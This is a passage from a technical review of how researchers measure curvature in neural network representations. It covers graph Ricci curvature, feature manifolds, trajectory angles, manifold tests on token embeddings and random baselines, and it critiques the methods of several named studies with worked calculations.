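Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton introduced in 1982, changes the distances on a smooth space over time according to its curvature. Positively curved regions shrink and negatively curved regions expand, which evens out the curvature. Hehl and colleagues asked whether the layers of a classifier change its activations in a similar way.

The networks were fully connected, with 7, 10 or 15 layers and 15, 25 or 50 units per layer. Each learned to separate two classes, such as the handwritten digits 1 and 7, or cars and planes. Each combination of architecture and data set had 50 training runs from different random starting weights, and every run reached more than 99% training accuracy. Computing the local Ricci evolution coefficient of a data point x then takes four steps.

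1. At each layer ℓ, link the data points to their nearest neighbours, with k equal to 5% of the data set.
2. Average κ over all links of x.
3. Take the same neighbours at layer ℓ + 1, count the hops between each of them and x, subtract the hops at layer ℓ, and average the differences.
4. Compute the correlation between the results of steps 2 and 3 across the layers.

A negative coefficient means that the neighbourhood of x expands most after the layers where its curvature is lowest, as in Ricci flow. The table shows averages over all data points and 50 networks. The last column uses a fast approximation of κ based only on the numbers of neighbours and triangles.

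| Task | 7 layers of 15 units | 15 layers of 50 units | 15 layers of 50 units, approximate κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | −0.51 | −0.61 | −0.84 |
| Sneakers and sandals | −0.43 | −0.54 | −0.83 |
| Shirts and dresses | −0.27 | −0.53 | −0.78 |
| Cars and planes | −0.44 | −0.76 | −0.89 |

Between 73% and 99% of data points had a negative coefficient, depending on the task and architecture. The approximation gave a more negative average than exact κ for all 45 combinations of image task and architecture. This suggests that the coefficient mainly reflects how many triangles surround a point, since the approximation reduces the transport problem to counts of triangles and neighbours.

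The coefficient also can't show whether positively curved regions contract, which is half of Ricci flow. A point's neighbours at layer ℓ are one hop from it by definition, so their distance from it at the next layer can stay the same or grow, but it can't shrink. A negative coefficient therefore means only that a point keeps its neighbours closer after layers where they are tightly linked to one another.

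### Untrained networks

Hehl and colleagues also tested untrained ten-layer networks, using 100 random initialisations for each of four synthetic data sets. The table compares these with trained ten-layer networks, whose results are given as a range over the three widths.

| Data set | Local coefficient, untrained | Local coefficient, trained | Global coefficient, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-I | −0.04 | −0.43 to −0.47 | −0.39 |
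| Syn-II | 0.04 | −0.29 to −0.41 | −0.35 |
| Syn-III | −0.02 | −0.59 to −0.66 | −0.23 |
| Syn-IV | −0.04 | −0.34 to −0.45 | −0.20 |

Untrained networks do not show the local pattern, so on these data sets it comes from training rather than from the architecture or the graph construction. Hehl and colleagues did not test untrained networks on the image tasks.

The last column refers to the global coefficient, an earlier measure by Baptista and colleagues that correlates the total Forman curvature of the graph with the change in all pairwise distances. It was negative in 89% to 99% of untrained networks. Hehl and colleagues explain that a densely linked graph has a very negative total Forman curvature and short distances, which leaves more room for the distances to grow. The global coefficient is therefore poor evidence that training produces Ricci flow.

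Training could make the local coefficient negative even if the network does not behave like Ricci flow. As a network separates two classes, the curvature of links within each class rises from layer to layer. If neighbourhoods also change less in the later layers, the two quantities will be negatively correlated even if neither affects the other. A ten-layer network gives only nine pairs of values per data point, so this shared drift could dominate the coefficient. One could test for it by pairing the curvature of one data point with the expansion around another point in the same network. If the coefficient stayed equally negative, the shared drift would explain it.

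Hehl and colleagues give more direct evidence that training groups the data by class. The share of links within classes, relative to chance, increased through the layers. But a curvature-based measure of the same grouping was fragile. It subtracts the average κ of links between classes from that of links within classes and divides by the spread. For the digits 1 and 7, this gap collapsed in the last layers because of five misclassified images out of 1,000. The network had placed them among images of the other class, so their links counted as between classes but had the high curvature of links within one. Without these five images, the gap grew from layer to layer.

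They also propose using the coefficient to decide when to stop training, because it fell sharply at first and then levelled off or rose once test accuracy had stabilised. This may be useful in practice whether or not the Ricci-flow interpretation is correct.

### Comparing a network with human judgments

Because κ needs only a graph, it can also describe data that aren't vectors. Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues (2025) used it in *Geometry matters* to compare the face-recognition network VGG-Face with human judgments of similarity. The judgments came from 2,710 people, who looked at three computer-generated faces at a time, from a set of 100, and picked the odd one out. The faces were either still frontal images (the 2D condition) or rotating heads (3D).

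The aligned version of VGG-Face keeps the original weights fixed up to a late layer and adds new layers trained separately for each condition to predict the human choices. It predicted the 2D and 3D choices about equally well, with scores of 0.72 and 0.69 respectively after correction for noise in the human data.

Torbati and colleagues linked each face to between 5 and 10 neighbours, depending on the local density, and ran 30 rounds of a discrete Ricci flow. Each round sets the length of a link to (1 − κ) times the current distance between its ends. By the definition of κ, this equals the optimal-transport distance between the neighbourhoods of the two ends. The flow distance between two faces is the length of the shortest path between them in the final graph.

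In the 2D condition, the flow distances of people and the aligned network correlated at 0.63. In the 3D condition they correlated at only 0.33, while Euclidean distances correlated at 0.54 and cosine distances at 0.43. Torbati and colleagues conclude that the network matched the human choices in 3D without reproducing the geometry behind them, and that the standard measures largely failed to detect this.

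The lower correlation does not show that flow distance is more accurate, because repeated flow exaggerates small differences. In the 2D human data, the curvatures formed two groups, centred on 0.18 and −0.08. If they stayed at these values for 30 rounds, links in the first group would shrink to 0.3% of their length and those in the second would grow tenfold (own calculation). The curvatures change during the flow, but the flow still pushes clusters apart. Two representations that group the faces slightly differently can therefore end up with very different distances.

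Much of the mismatch also appeared with simpler measures. Torbati and colleagues compared each face's distances separately and found that, in 3D, the distances for female faces matched human judgments less well than those for male faces. This difference was visible with Euclidean distance. Shortest paths without Ricci flow also lowered the correlations and made them more scattered, so part of the effect comes from using a graph.

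They also compared the graphs directly, using the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of κ and the heat diffusion distance, which compares how heat would spread through the two graphs.

| Measure and condition | People and aligned network | People and original network | Aligned and original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature distributions, 2D | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Curvature distributions, 3D | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
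| Heat diffusion, 2D | 1.60 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| Heat diffusion, 3D | 1.69 | 2.08 | 1.79 |

In Torbati and colleagues' table, the aligned 3D network is equally far from the original network and from people on curvature, and closer to people on heat diffusion. These results don't support their statement that it is closer to the original network on both measures. They support the weaker conclusion that the aligned network resembles people less in 3D than in 2D.

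Curvature describes how the representations differ, which a single correlation between distance tables would not show. The 3D human judgments produced two groups of links, with mean curvatures of 0.19 and −0.10, which is consistent with a graph of tight clusters joined by looser connections. The aligned 3D network produced a single group with a mean of 0.07, and the original network produced a single group with a mean of 0.01.

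### Personas in language models

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) make the stronger claim that a language model's representations of personas lie on a curved surface with few dimensions. They gave three models about 2,000 persona descriptions, 1,500 from a synthetic collection and 500 of literary characters, and had the models answer 40 questions in each role. For each persona, they averaged the activations in one middle layer at the last token of each answer, then subtracted the average without a persona. They then reduced the vectors from about 4,096 dimensions to between 200 and 500, keeping 99% of the variance.

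The surface's dimension is the number of directions in which one can move within it. If the surface bends, this number can be much smaller than the effective dimension of the whole data set. Two estimators of the surface's dimension gave similar results. One counts the directions in which nearby points vary more than noise would, and the other uses the distances from each point to its neighbours. The estimates were 20 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 17 to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and 15 to 17 for Mistral-7B.

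Professional personas such as teachers and engineers tended to have positive curvature, while fictional characters tended to have negative curvature. Xu and colleagues call this an intrinsic property of the surface. However, the convergence condition of García Trillos and Weber would require far more than 10¹⁸ points for a 20-dimensional surface, even with balls half as large as the surface's curved features (own calculation). With 2,000 points, κ can measure how tightly the neighbourhoods of different personas are connected, but not the Ricci curvature of a surface.

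### What the density check removes

Uneven sampling could produce such a difference between persona types. If the collection contains many similar professionals and few similar fictional characters, the professionals will have closer neighbours regardless of the surface's shape. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the personas into five groups by local density and compared the types within each group. Curvature still differed between types in every group (p < 0.001), so density is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, personas within a group can still differ somewhat in density.

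They also report non-significant rank correlations between density and curvature of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.06 for the three models. With about 2,000 independent personas, all three would be significant at the 5% level, even after correction for three tests (own calculation). The correlations are still small, which is what matters for the check. But such small correlations are hard to reconcile with the description of professionals as dense and positively curved and fictional characters as sparse and negatively curved. If both groups strongly fit that description, density and curvature should be clearly correlated across the whole set.

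Matching on density leaves other explanations open:

- **Dimension.** If fictional characters vary in more directions than professionals, their neighbourhoods would overlap less and their curvature could be lower at the same density. Xu and colleagues report dimension for each model and layer, but not for each type of persona.
- **Neighbourhood size.** They set k to five times the estimated dimension, or roughly 75 to 115 neighbours. They also tried three and ten times the dimension, but report only the effect on task scores, not on curvature.
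- **Random data.** They tested their distance estimates on a sphere and on a rolled-up sheet, but did not report curvature for either. The sphere would have been an easy test of whether the method returns the correct sign.
- **Source of the personas.** The literary characters come from a different collection, so differences in how the descriptions are written could also separate them from the professionals.

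Xu and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence for curvature. They tested how often a distance correctly identifies which of two personas behaves more like a third. For Llama, Euclidean distance was correct in 62.1% of cases and their graph distance in 68.2%. Their graph distance rescales each direction by how much nearby personas vary along it. Without this rescaling, it scored 63.8%, so the rescaling accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 percentage points gained. Isomap, another graph method without rescaling, scored 65.8%, which would attribute more of the gain to the use of a graph. Paths through a graph can also outperform straight lines on a surface that is bent but intrinsically flat, so the gain is not a test of intrinsic curvature.

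The rescaling also complicates their flatness measure, the ratio of graph distance to Euclidean distance, where they treat a ratio of 1 as flat. The rescaled graph distance is measured in local standard deviations, while Euclidean distance is in the units of the activations. Multiplying all activations by ten would leave the graph distance almost unchanged and make the Euclidean distance ten times as large (own derivation). A ratio of 1 therefore has no special meaning unless the two distances are first put on a common scale.

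### Token activations in HELM

He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, used curvature to motivate a language model that works entirely in hyperbolic space. They ran 1,000 text samples from RedPajama, a large collection of training text, through several existing language models. They then built nearest-neighbour graphs from the final-layer activations, which they describe inaccurately as token embeddings, and computed Ollivier-Ricci curvature with all the mass on the immediate neighbours. Most values were negative, and they varied widely.

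He et al. interpret the negative values as a sign of hierarchy among tokens, and the variation as a reason to use several hyperbolic spaces with different curvatures, one for each expert (a part of the network that processes only some of the tokens). Both conclusions need a stated k and a random baseline, but they report neither. When distance is counted in hops, high-dimensional noise also gives negative values, and these vary between links because points differ in how many neighbours they have and how many they share.

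One also cannot convert κ into the curvature of an expert's hyperbolic space, because κ changes with k even for the same activations, whereas the curvature of a hyperbolic space is fixed by its distance formula. The measurement provides little evidence that the activations are hyperbolic, though it may have been a useful inspiration for the design.

### Differences between the studies

| Study | Points per graph | Neighbours | Length of links | Dimensions | Reported sign | Comparison |
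|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hehl and colleagues | About 1,000 images for digits 1 and 7 | 5% of points | One hop | 15 to 50, no reduction | Rises within classes | Untrained networks, synthetic data only |
| Torbati and colleagues | 100 faces | 5 to 10 | One hop at the start of the flow | 4,096 in the fixed network, 300 in the first added layer; none for people | Both signs | Original VGG-Face |
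| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas | About 75 to 115 | Rescaled by local variation | About 4,096, reduced to 200–500 | Positive for professionals, negative for fictional characters | Groups of equal density |
| He and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No reduction described | Mostly negative | None |

A difference in the number of neighbours is enough to make κ values incomparable. For 1,000 random points in a very high dimension, raising the average number of neighbours from ten to fifty changes κ from about −1.1 to about −0.1 (own estimate, with hop counts), because the graph gains short routes even though the points are the same. A mostly negative result with few neighbours and a mixed result with a hundred could therefore come from similar data.

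Link lengths also affect the measured curvature, since the rescaled lengths used by Xu and colleagues reflect differences in local variation that hop counts leave out. Reducing the number of dimensions can change which points are neighbours. A persona's curvature is an average over all its links, which hides the kind of two-group pattern that Torbati and colleagues found by looking at links individually.

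The negative numbers from Hehl and colleagues, such as −0.6, are correlations between curvature and expansion. They can occur in a network where every link has positive curvature, so they are not evidence for or against the negative κ that He and colleagues report for language models.

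## Bent curves and surfaces inside activation space

Graph curvature describes how neighbourhoods in a data set connect. Researchers can also follow a single quantity, such as a count or a date, and check whether the activations move along a straight line or a curve as it increases. The activations for all values of a feature form a feature manifold. If the feature is a single number, the manifold is one-dimensional, so it can have extrinsic curvature but no intrinsic curvature.

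### From averages to a curve

To find the curve, researchers average the activations of many tokens that share a value, which removes most of the other differences between those tokens. They then join the averages in order or fit a smooth curve through them. They measure the bending by dividing the length of the curve by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio is 1 for a straight line and about 1.11 for a quarter circle. A semicircle of radius 1 has length π and its ends are 2 apart, so its ratio is π/2, or about 1.57. The ratio is infinite for a full circle because its ends meet. The days of the week form a loop, so researchers have to measure between chosen pairs of days instead.

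Noise in the averages can make a straight line look bent. Suppose the true averages for 150 values lie on a straight line, one unit apart, and individual tokens scatter around them at a typical distance of 10. With 100 tokens per value, the noise adds 2 to the squared length of each step, so a step measures √3 instead of 1. The ends stay about 149 apart, so the ratio of path length to end-to-end distance is 1.73, higher than for a semicircle. With 10,000 tokens per value, the ratio falls to 1.01 (own calculation). Fitting a smooth curve also removes most of this error.

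Modell and colleagues give a reason for measuring distance along the curve. Suppose the cosine similarity of two activations is a function g(s²) of the distance s between their feature values. If the activations have length one, the squared Euclidean distance between them is 2 − 2g(s²), which is close to −2g′(0)s² when s is small. Adding up the lengths of many small steps along the curve therefore recovers the distances between feature values up to a constant factor, however the curve bends.

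### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such a curve. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations at each character count.

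The 150 averages form a twisting curve. Six directions hold 95% of their variance, whereas a straight line would need only one. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Such a result is poor evidence that a feature lies on a straight line, because a linear probe also predicts positions along a perfect semicircle with an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986 (own calculation).

The curve also ripples. Averages for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, but as the counts get further apart, their cosine similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this with a toy model in which points on a circle should resemble only their close neighbours. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but fitting the points into five produces ripples. If points should resemble only their very closest neighbours, the cosine similarity in five dimensions falls to 0 at 72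 degrees around the circle and to −0.25 at 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. The ratio of curve length to straight-line distance between opposite points is 3.5, compared with 1.57 for a plain circle (own calculations). A high ratio can therefore come from many small ripples as well as from one large bend.

Interventions show that the model uses these directions. Removing them greatly increased prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also replaced the average for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six directions was enough to alter where the model broke the line.

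The 2026 version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* explains why bending is useful. Some attention heads, components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count to align it with a similar curve for the line width. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between matching points on the two curves is at most about 0.25. Afterwards it is almost 1, with a small offset that makes the head respond when the line is nearly full. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the remaining space. A linear map can only stretch or shift a straight line through the origin, not rotate it into such an alignment. Keeping 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line would also require some very long vectors.

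### Four ordinal tasks in open models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether such curves are common. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks: bracket depth, Python indentation, position in a table (row and column) and the order of magnitude of numbers. For each value, they averaged the activations and measured how much of the variance between averages lay along a single direction.

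Bracket depth and table columns gave the cleanest result, with more than 90% along one direction in the middle and late layers. Indentation needed two or three directions to reach 90%, and table rows needed one to four. Numeric magnitude needed four or five, and its averages were not in numerical order, although a linear probe predicted magnitude moderately well. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when the model can read the value from the token itself, and more complicated shapes appear when the value depends on other tokens or on meaning.

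They describe the 90% result as a replication of the curved manifold for character counts, but a large share of variance along one direction is evidence of straightness. A semicircle has 84% of its variance along one direction, and an arc must span less than about 140 degrees to exceed 90% (own calculation). For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, it is doubtful that the averages form even a nearly straight line. The average for depth 0 points in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. One outlier is enough to produce a 90% share if the other ten averages scatter randomly around a common centre, each at a tenth of the outlier's distance from it (own calculation).

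The random-direction controls test whether a few directions contain the information about a value. Bassi and Tomar took the three directions that best separate the averages and replaced a token's position along them with the position of a token that had a different value. They then repeated this with three random directions. The table shows how much a probe's score fell. The score is accuracy, except for numeric magnitude, where it is R², which can fall far below zero.

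| Variable | Gemma-2-2B, chosen directions | Gemma-2-2B, random directions | Qwen3-4B, chosen directions | Qwen3-4B, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.342 | 0.002 | 0.415 | 0.001 |
| Indentation | 0.492 | −0.001 | 0.519 | −0.001 |
| Table row | 0.583 | 0.009 | 0.633 | 0.010 |
| Table column | 0.738 | below 0.001 | 0.648 | 0.007 |
| Numeric magnitude | 8.24 | 0.001 | 22.2 | 3.10 |

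Bassi and Tomar state that the chosen directions had more than 28 times the effect of random ones in every case, but the ratio is only about 7 for numeric magnitude in Qwen3-4B. The control is also easy to beat, because three random directions out of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 hold about 0.1% of the variance on average, so swapping them changes almost nothing. The three directions with the largest overall variance would be a stricter control. Numeric magnitude shows a large drop without any ordered curve, so the drop is not evidence of a curve. Bassi and Tomar claim only that the information is concentrated in these directions, and they did not test whether the models use them when generating text.

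### Angles between successive steps

Trajectory curvature measures bending without requiring a known variable. It is computed from the activations x₁, x₂, x₃, … of successive tokens at one layer, or of one token at successive layers. The step from each activation to the next is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature at a point is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it. This angle is 0 degrees on a straight line and 180 degrees when the path reverses.

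The angle expected from noise depends on whether the steps or the points are independent. If the steps are independent and have no preferred direction, their dot product averages zero and the angle is about 90 degrees. In 768 dimensions it varies by only about 2 degrees. If the points are independent, the second step tends to undo the first, because both contain x₂ with opposite signs. Let V be the average squared distance of the points from their mean. The dot product of the two steps then averages −V and the squared length of each step averages 2V, so the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. Distance concentration gives the same result. It makes the three points nearly equidistant, so they form a triangle with angles of about 60 degrees, and a path along two of its sides turns by about 120 degrees.

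Real sequences may be in between. If neighbouring points have correlation ρ, points two steps apart have correlation ρ², points three steps apart have ρ³ and so on, then the cosine is −(1 − ρ)/2 (own derivation).

| Sequence | Cosine between steps | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0° |
| Independent steps | 0 | 90° |
| Fading correlation, ρ = 0.5 | −0.25 | 104° |
| Fading correlation, ρ = 0.25 | −0.375 | 112° |
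| Independent points | −0.5 | 120° |

A correlation of 0.25 between neighbouring tokens is enough to lower the angle from 120 to 112 degrees, a drop similar in size to the average measured in trained GPT-2 models. A path with an angle of 112 degrees is still more jagged than a random walk. Researchers call the drop "straightening", but an angle above 90 degrees does not show that a model could predict the next activation by extending a line. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related link between response timescale and trajectory curvature to measure straightening in brain scans.

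*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) measured the angle in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. In both models it was lowest in the middle layers. Before training, Pythia's angles were high and nearly the same at every layer, as expected if the activations of neighbouring tokens were almost independent. The angle also predicted the model's uncertainty about the next token, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, which corresponds to 2% of the variance.

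King and colleagues then shifted activations by a fifth of the length of the next step. Shifts along the directions of the recent path changed the uncertainty in line with the change in angle, while shifts along random directions or the directions of greatest overall variance did not. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but the recent path also carries information about the recent words, so the shifts don't isolate the effect of the angle. They also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature, which modestly lowered uncertainty without worsening prediction.

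Context also affects the angle. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* that the middle layers of Gemma-2-27B straightened natural text more than the same tokens in shuffled order. They also gave the model random walks on a grid whose 36 positions were labelled with ordinary words. After a longer walk, the model predicted valid moves better and the paths through activation space were straighter. In question-and-answer prompts with several examples, straightening was inconsistent and did not track performance.

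As a complementary measure, they computed Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. Because they first rescaled every step to length one, this curvature equals 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two steps (own derivation). It therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the angle itself.

Other work relates the paths to reading. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, report straighter paths at the ends of sentences, followed by larger steps. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) links departures from the recent path to human processing difficulty, but finds almost no persistence of direction at the layer used for prediction and concludes that the model effectively computes each word afresh there. If persistence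 means the cosine between successive steps, a value near zero is consistent with independent steps, whereas unrelated points would give −0.5.

### Paths across layers

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) followed single tokens from layer to layer in BERT and similar models, and compared each path with random paths that had the same step lengths. Of the 1,100 angles between consecutive steps in 100 sentences, BERT-base had 25 below 80 degrees and 20 above 100 degrees, while the random paths had none in either range. The path length in BERT-base was 5.29 times the distance between the path's ends, compared with 3.42 times for random paths.

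The ends of a path of N equal steps in random directions are about √N steps apart, so the ratio of the path's length to the distance between its ends is also about √N, or 3.46 for BERT-base's 12 steps. The steps need to cancel only slightly to raise this ratio to 5.29. If they are equal in length, an average angle of 93 degrees between all pairs, rather than 90, is enough (own calculations). BERT also rescales its activations after every layer, which keeps the path within a limited region and could cause such cancellation without any learning. Measuring the ratio in an untrained BERT would test this explanation.

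Di Sipio and colleagues interpret the bends as a sign that attention curves the representation space, by analogy with gravity. They acknowledge that their measurements are only indirect. The measurements can't distinguish a bent path in flat space from a path through curved space.

### Counting points in growing balls

One can study a surface with unknown coordinates by counting the points within a distance r of a chosen point. On an evenly covered m-dimensional surface, the count grows roughly as rᵐ, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r has a slope of about m. Curvature changes the slope slightly. For distances measured along a two-dimensional surface, the slope at r = 1 is 1.83 on a unit sphere, 2 in the flat plane and 2.16 in the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1 (own calculation).

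Michael Robinson and co-workers measured how the number of token embeddings within a ball grows with its radius in language models and, in an earlier paper, reported negative Ricci curvature. The sign is hard to interpret because uneven token density can produce the same growth in flat space. If the density around a token in a flat plane increases with the square of the distance and is 10% higher one unit away, the counts mimic a curvature of about −0.6. High dimension makes the measurement even harder. If the count grows as the 53rd power of the radius, increasing the radius of a ball that contains one token by only 23% would bring in GPT-2's entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (own calculations).

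Robinson, Dey and Chiang's later paper, *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), runs three tests around every token to check whether the embeddings lie on a smooth surface.

- **Manifold test.** A smooth surface without sharp bends should have one slope, so a significant change in slope counts against it.
- **Fibre bundle tests, at small and large radii.** A fibre bundle here is roughly a surface thickened by small variations in extra directions. Small balls extend in all these directions and larger ones grow only along the surface, so the slope may fall with radius but not rise. A significant rise counts against this model.

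The slope can rise where pieces of different dimension meet. If a token lies on a thread attached to a sheet, small balls around it contain only the thread, and the slope is 1. Once the balls reach the sheet, the slope rises towards 2.

Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B with a significance threshold of 0.001. All four models had tokens that failed the manifold test, and all except Pythia also had tokens that failed a fibre bundle test. In GPT-2 the irregular tokens can only begin a word, and in Pythia they were mostly word fragments. A failure means that the surface either is not smooth there or bends too sharply for the assumed scale. A pass is not evidence of a smooth surface, because the test may lack power. No test on a finite set of points can rule out every smooth surface, since some smooth curve always passes through all of them.

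Failures of the manifold test may also reflect distance concentration. Around a typical point among 50,000 Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, the slope falls from about 139 when the ball contains 70 points to about 67 when it contains 7,900 (own calculation). The space is flat, but the slope changes because the radii are far too large for the rᵐ rule to hold. Failures of the fibre bundle tests are more informative, because this kind of noise makes the slope fall rather than rise.

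### Where curvature has no value

Curvature describes how a surface bends away from its tangent space, the flat space that best matches it at a point. Where a thread meets a sheet, no single tangent space exists, because the thread has one dimension and the sheet has two. Robinson and colleagues name two other shapes that a smooth surface can't have: a cusp, which ends in a sharp tip, and a pinch point, like the joint between two sausages in a chain.

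An estimator still returns a number at such a point, but the number depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a paper cone is made by cutting a quarter out of a disc and joining the edges. A circle of radius r around the tip then has length 1.5πr instead of 2πr. On a smooth surface with curvature K, the missing length is about πKr³/3 for a small circle. Using this formula at the tip gives K = 1.5/r², which grows without limit as the circle shrinks, from 1.5 at r = 1 to 150 at r = 0.1 and 15,000 at r = 0.01 (own calculation). Ollivier-Ricci curvature is still defined on a graph that passes through such points, but it doesn't estimate the curvature of a surface there.

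### Distance set by a later output

All these methods use distances between the activations themselves, although later layers may ignore some of the differences. A pullback metric instead measures a small change in an activation by how far it moves a later output. Let f be the function from the activation x to the output, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives at x. A small step δ moves the output by about Jδ, so its squared length is

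δᵀ JᵀJ δ.

The length of a small step between activations can be measured by how far it moves the output. If the output is (2x, 0) for an activation (x, y), a step of 1 along x has length 2 and a step along y has length 0. The distance between two activations is the length of the shortest path between them when every small step is measured this way.

A pullback metric can leave activation space flat. If f is linear, JᵀJ is the same everywhere and the space is flat. The space is also flat under a nonlinear f if the output has no more dimensions than the activation, J has full rank and output distance is Euclidean, because small regions then inherit flat distances from the output. Intrinsic curvature can appear if the output has more dimensions than the activation, if the output's own distance is curved, or if the metric is restricted to a surface within activation space (own derivation).

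In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to layer-9 activations of BERT. They trained a separate encoder to compress each activation from 768 to 64 dimensions, and used its output instead of the output of BERT's later layers. Their metric therefore describes the sensitivity of this encoder, not of BERT. They used a 64 × 64 matrix based on JJᵀ instead of JᵀJ, and acknowledge that calling it a pullback metric is an abuse of language.

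For each sentence, they averaged the token matrices with a method suited to such matrices and trained a classifier on the result. It outperformed a classifier trained on ordinary average activations at judging grammar, commonsense claims and whether one sentence implies another. It stayed at chance on the negative control, a fact-checking set designed to exclude superficial cues. However, an encoder with random weights already beat the ordinary average, and training it added only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so most of the gain does not come from geometry that the encoder learned. Input size could also contribute, since a symmetric 64 × 64 matrix gives the classifier 2,080 numbers per sentence instead of 768.

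## Random baselines and what each one rules out

Few of the measurements described so far come with a random baseline, the same statistic computed on data that lack the structure in question. Random data are easy to generate, but there are several kinds, and each rules out a different explanation for the result.

| Random data | What they keep | What they destroy | What a difference from them shows |
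|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Number of points and coordinates | Everything else | The data are not noise spread equally over all directions |
| Gaussian with matched covariance | Variance in every direction, and so the effective dimension | Clusters, branches, curves, outliers | The data have structure beyond their covariance |
| Each coordinate shuffled across points | The values in each coordinate | Relations between coordinates | The coordinates do not vary independently |
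| Matched lengths, random directions | The length of every vector | All directions | Lengths alone do not produce the result |
| Untrained network | Architecture, tokeniser and prompt | Learned weights | Training changed the statistic |
| Shuffled hierarchy labels | Every activation | The match between points and tree | The activations follow the hierarchy, at least coarsely |

The isotropic Gaussian is the least informative baseline, because activations' unequal variances are usually enough to distinguish them from it, even if the activations have no tree structure.

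A Gaussian with matched covariance removes this problem, but only if the covariance is estimated from enough points. A prompt of 50 tokens spans at most 49 directions, so random points drawn from its covariance have an effective dimension of at most 49. If the tokens were pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, their mean relative delta would be 0.009 and the "matched" baseline would be about 0.086, so the noise would look strongly tree-like. With 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, the baseline is still 33% too high, and with 10,000 points it is 4% too high (own calculations). For short prompts, researchers can estimate the covariance by subtracting each prompt's average from its tokens and pooling the results over many prompts. A real hierarchy also affects the covariance, because a split between two large branches adds variance along the direction that separates them. The baseline keeps that variance,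 so comparing against it can understate real tree structure.

Shuffling each coordinate separately keeps that coordinate's values, including any extreme ones, but removes correlations between coordinates, which usually raises the effective dimension. If 768 coordinates have equal variances and a root-mean-square correlation of 0.1, shuffling raises the effective dimension from 89 to 768 (own calculation). In neuroscience, *Revealing stimulus-dependent dynamics through statistical complexity* (2025) uses a similar shuffle, which keeps each unit's distribution of firing rates but destroys coordination between units. A difference between the real and shuffled data shows that the units are coordinated, but doesn't show how they are coordinated.

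Random vectors with matched lengths reproduce the effect of a distant token on the diameter. A similar issue arose with brain recordings. One comparison used simulated neurons that fire independently at their observed rates. Critics argued that fluctuations in the population's overall firing rate, which independent neurons lack, could explain the result. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013) responds to these critics.

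Comparing a trained network with an untrained one controls for the effects of repeated words and normalisation steps on δ_rel. But training can change δ_rel just by changing the effective dimension of the representations. A single random initialisation, as in the atlas, also does not show how much δ_rel varies between initialisations.

Shuffling labels cannot test δ, because δ does not depend on labels. It suits statistics that compare activations with a known tree, but activations can pass the test while matching little of the tree's structure. For example, suppose eight categories sit at the ends of a tree with three levels of two-way splits, and the activations separate the two halves of the tree but have no finer grouping. Tree distances and activation distances then correlate at 0.91. Only one of the 35 ways to divide eight categories into two halves gives a correlation this high, so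 the p-value is about 0.03 even though the activations lack two of the three levels. Shuffling labels only within each half leaves the correlation at 0.91 every time, which shows that it reflects only the top split (own calculation).

### Two baselines with opposite conclusions

Suppose 1,000 activations have a δ_rel of 0.10, while isotropic noise with the same number of coordinates scores 0.08 and noise with matched covariance scores 0.14. The activations then look less tree-like than the isotropic noise but more tree-like than the covariance-matched noise.

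For 1,000 points, 4,096 directions of equal variance produce a value of about 0.08, while 0.14 corresponds to an effective dimension of roughly 1,200 (own estimates). The two baselines therefore differ because the matched one has unequal variances. It is the fairer baseline, since the activations have the same variances.

This comparison shows only that the activations have a lower δ_rel than Gaussian noise with the same covariance. Clusters at equal distances from each other could cause this without any deeper hierarchy. So could a single distant token that lengthens the diameter by 40%, which would lower δ_rel from 0.14 to 0.10. Rescaling the matched random vectors to the lengths of the real ones tests for such a token. The average quartet score is a better test for branching.

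### Positive controls

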